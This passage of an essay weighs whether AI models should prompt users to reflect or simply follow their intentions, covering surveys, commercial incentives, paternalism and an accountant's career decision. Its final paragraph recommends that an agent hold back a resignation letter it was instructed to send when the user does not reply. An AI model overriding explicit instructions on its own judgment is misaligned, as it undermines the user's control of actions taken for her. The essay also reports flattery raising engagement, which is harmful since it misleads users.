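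The objections to influence are more informative, because people volunteered them. Many wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human", which a reflection aid can do only if it helps people think without steering them. None of the 1,500 asked for help with inner harmony or meaning in life. They may never have thought a chatbot could help with these, or they may not want it to. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that people often distinguished between what AI should do by default and what it should do on request. With that distinction, someone could ask for searching questions without imposing them on everybody else.

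Companies have mixed reasons to offer help with reflection. Flattery made participants in Cheng and colleagues' study more willing to use the assistant again, and rating replies one at a time discourages assistants from asking questions. Companies also compete to get work done quickly. Infobae reports OpenAI's claim that its GPT-6.2 models produce better results with less text.

The extra text costs too little to be an obstacle. OpenAI charges developers $40 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of GPT-6.2 Astra's output. If the accountant's whole conversation needed 3,000 tokens of questions and comments, they would cost 12 cents. Her time costs far more, and in a short trial a rival that answers immediately will probably look better.

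The incentive is different in education, where schools and universities have a reason to pay for such help because they want students to learn. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all introduced study modes that question students and give them hints before, or instead of, the answer. Hardly anyone has a similar reason to pay for the accountant's conversation. The training college might, since it doesn't want trainees to drop out, but it also has places to fill. The accountant could pay for it herself, but she would first have to know that she needed it.

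### When is questioning paternalistic?

Philosophers usually call an act paternalistic if it interferes with someone's choice, without their consent, for their own good. By that standard, many of the assistant's questions are not paternalistic. It can't book a train without asking for the date. If the accountant has asked it to challenge her plans, she has consented. A question about whether she is ready to take charge of thirty children is partly for the children's sake, so paternalism isn't the right complaint even if the question annoys her.

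Refusing to fill in her application until she explains her reasons would be paternalistic, however good the questions were, and so would raising the mortgage a fourth time after she has said she's dealt with it. Disguised questioning is worse than either, because she can't refuse questioning she doesn't know is happening.

A single unrequested question from an assistant is harder to judge. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, somebody may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, Mill thought that others should only warn him, because he alone can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Telling the accountant once that the training year is unpaid is a warning of this kind, and it serves her existing wish not to run out of money. Teaching might not suit her,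 but she is entitled to take that risk. An assistant can offer to talk it over, which she can decline.

This rule fails some of the people who most need to be asked questions. Bob is happy with his conspiracy theories and will decline every offer to examine them. The assistant can still refuse to tell him falsehoods, since that limits only what the assistant does and leaves Bob free to look elsewhere. If it went further, it would be deciding which satisfied users are mistaken about their own lives, and its makers have given people little reason to trust them with that decision.

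### Which tasks suit each approach?

| Task | What suits it best | What the other approach adds |
|---|---|---|
| An agent booking travel or repairing a spreadsheet | Following instructions, staying in scope and reporting obstacles | A question before any step that is hard to undo |
| A vague but familiar request, such as improving a letter | Guessing the intention, with a quick question if the guess is shaky | Very little |
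| Learning to explain fractions | Questions and hints | The user picks the subject and can ask for the answer |
| An unfamiliar decision that is hard to reverse | An offer to think it through | The user can decline, and gives the final instruction |

Helping the accountant reflect conflicts with following her intentions when she says, "Just tell me whether to accept." She clearly wants an answer, and asking her another question would go against that. But a recommendation may end her thinking a day before she would have noticed the problem herself. The assistant can answer, say how unsure it is, and name the one fact that would change its recommendation. She loses some of the benefit of working it out herself, but she is allowed to prefer an answer.

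The conflict is sharper when an agent is already acting for her. Suppose that on Tuesday she tells it to send two letters on Friday morning, one accepting her place at the college and one resigning from her firm. On Thursday she sits in on a lesson and writes to the agent that it was awful. If the agent follows its instructions, it will send both letters despite her doubts. Holding both back could lose her the place because of one bad afternoon. The agent should ask her on Thursday night whether to send them. If she doesn't reply, it should probably hold back the resignation and, provided that she can still withdraw from the course later, send the acceptance.
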